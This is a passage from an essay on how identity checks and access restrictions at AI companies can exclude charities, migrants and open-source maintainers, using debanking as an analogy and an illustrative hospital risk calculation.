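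Charities can be severely affected. A British study found that 42% of Muslim-led charities had lost all banking services, according to *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* (Merrick, 2025). Charities with banking problems may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. One aid worker in the Middle East recalled local suppliers coming to the office and demanding payment at gunpoint because a bank had delayed a transfer. The Muslim Charities Forum reports that some charities without accounts used large amounts of cash or their trustees' personal accounts instead. This made the money harder to trace, even though the banks had reduced their own risk.

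AI companies have similar incentives. Half an hour of an employee's time on an appeal may cost more than the $20 a customer pays each month. It may be cheaper to exclude a small country, or a type of firm that takes a long time to check. Anthropic's ownership rule already excludes a class of firms, and in June the company cut off every user because it couldn't separate the ones it had to exclude from the rest. Users who lose access may also turn to less visible options, such as a relay or a downloaded model.

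American AI companies mostly set their own rules, while banks can face large fines for serving the wrong customer. If governments introduced similar fines for AI companies, more groups would probably lose access.

### How far the companies' remedies go

OpenAI and Anthropic check only some users, allow retries or appeals, and offer individuals limited access to their cybersecurity programmes. People who don't qualify for OpenAI's programme keep standard access to ChatGPT. How much this helps depends on why a person failed the check.

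| Reason for exclusion | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted document | Most users never face a check | A flagged user has nothing to submit |
| Wrongful rejection | Retries, another ID, review by staff | Errors that recur because of the user's face or phone |
| Unsupported country or owner | An appeal, if the company got the facts wrong | Everyone to whom the rule really applies |
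| No affiliation | Individual access at the lowest level | The most capable tools |

Keeping ordinary access is the most valuable of these. A student who fails the check for a special hacking tool can still use ChatGPT for her coursework. But if the company demands ID because it has flagged her account, she may lose the account. Selective checks also protect people only if the flags are fair. A system that flags VPNs or foreign payment cards will send more migrants and travellers to the ID check, even if it doesn't use nationality.

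Appeals work best for simple mistakes. Anthropic's staff can recheck a blurry photo, but rechecking doesn't help someone who has no passport. Anthropic could accept other evidence, such as a video call or a letter from a refugee agency. That would take more staff time and give impostors another way in, so it would suit ordinary accounts better than restricted tools.

### When defenders lose the tools and attackers don't

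Excluding an honest novelist mainly harms the novelist, but excluding someone who defends widely used software can also harm the people who use that software.

Suppose a hospital's systems rely on 50 pieces of open-source software, each with its own maintainer. A maintainer with access to a restricted model can fix enough flaws to leave a 0.5% chance that attackers find a serious one in a given year. Without access, the chance is 10%. If all 50 maintainers have access, the hospital has about a 22% chance of being exposed through at least one piece of software. If five lack access, that rises to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds more generally. An attacker needs only one way in, so a programme that reaches 90% of defenders can provide much less than 90% of the benefit.

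The attackers in this example don't need the restricted model, since they can download GLM‑5.3. The maintainers should download it too, but that gives them no head start over the attackers. The restricted model would, but a maintainer who has to spend three months proving who she is before she gets it loses much of that head start.

Large companies with access can make up for some of this by examining open-source code themselves and reporting the flaws they find. The volunteer still has to understand each report and write a fix, possibly without access to the tool that found the flaw.

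AI companies could instead check that a maintainer controls her project, without requiring an employer. They could ask her to publish a one-time code in the project's official repository, which only someone with control over it can do, and then let her use the restricted model on that project alone. This would also show whether she is entitled to test that software, which a passport check can't. It wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who had control of XZ Utils, and an attacker could learn about flaws in any project he took over. But it would let in many of the people who keep widely used software safe, and most attackers would first have to gain control of a real project.
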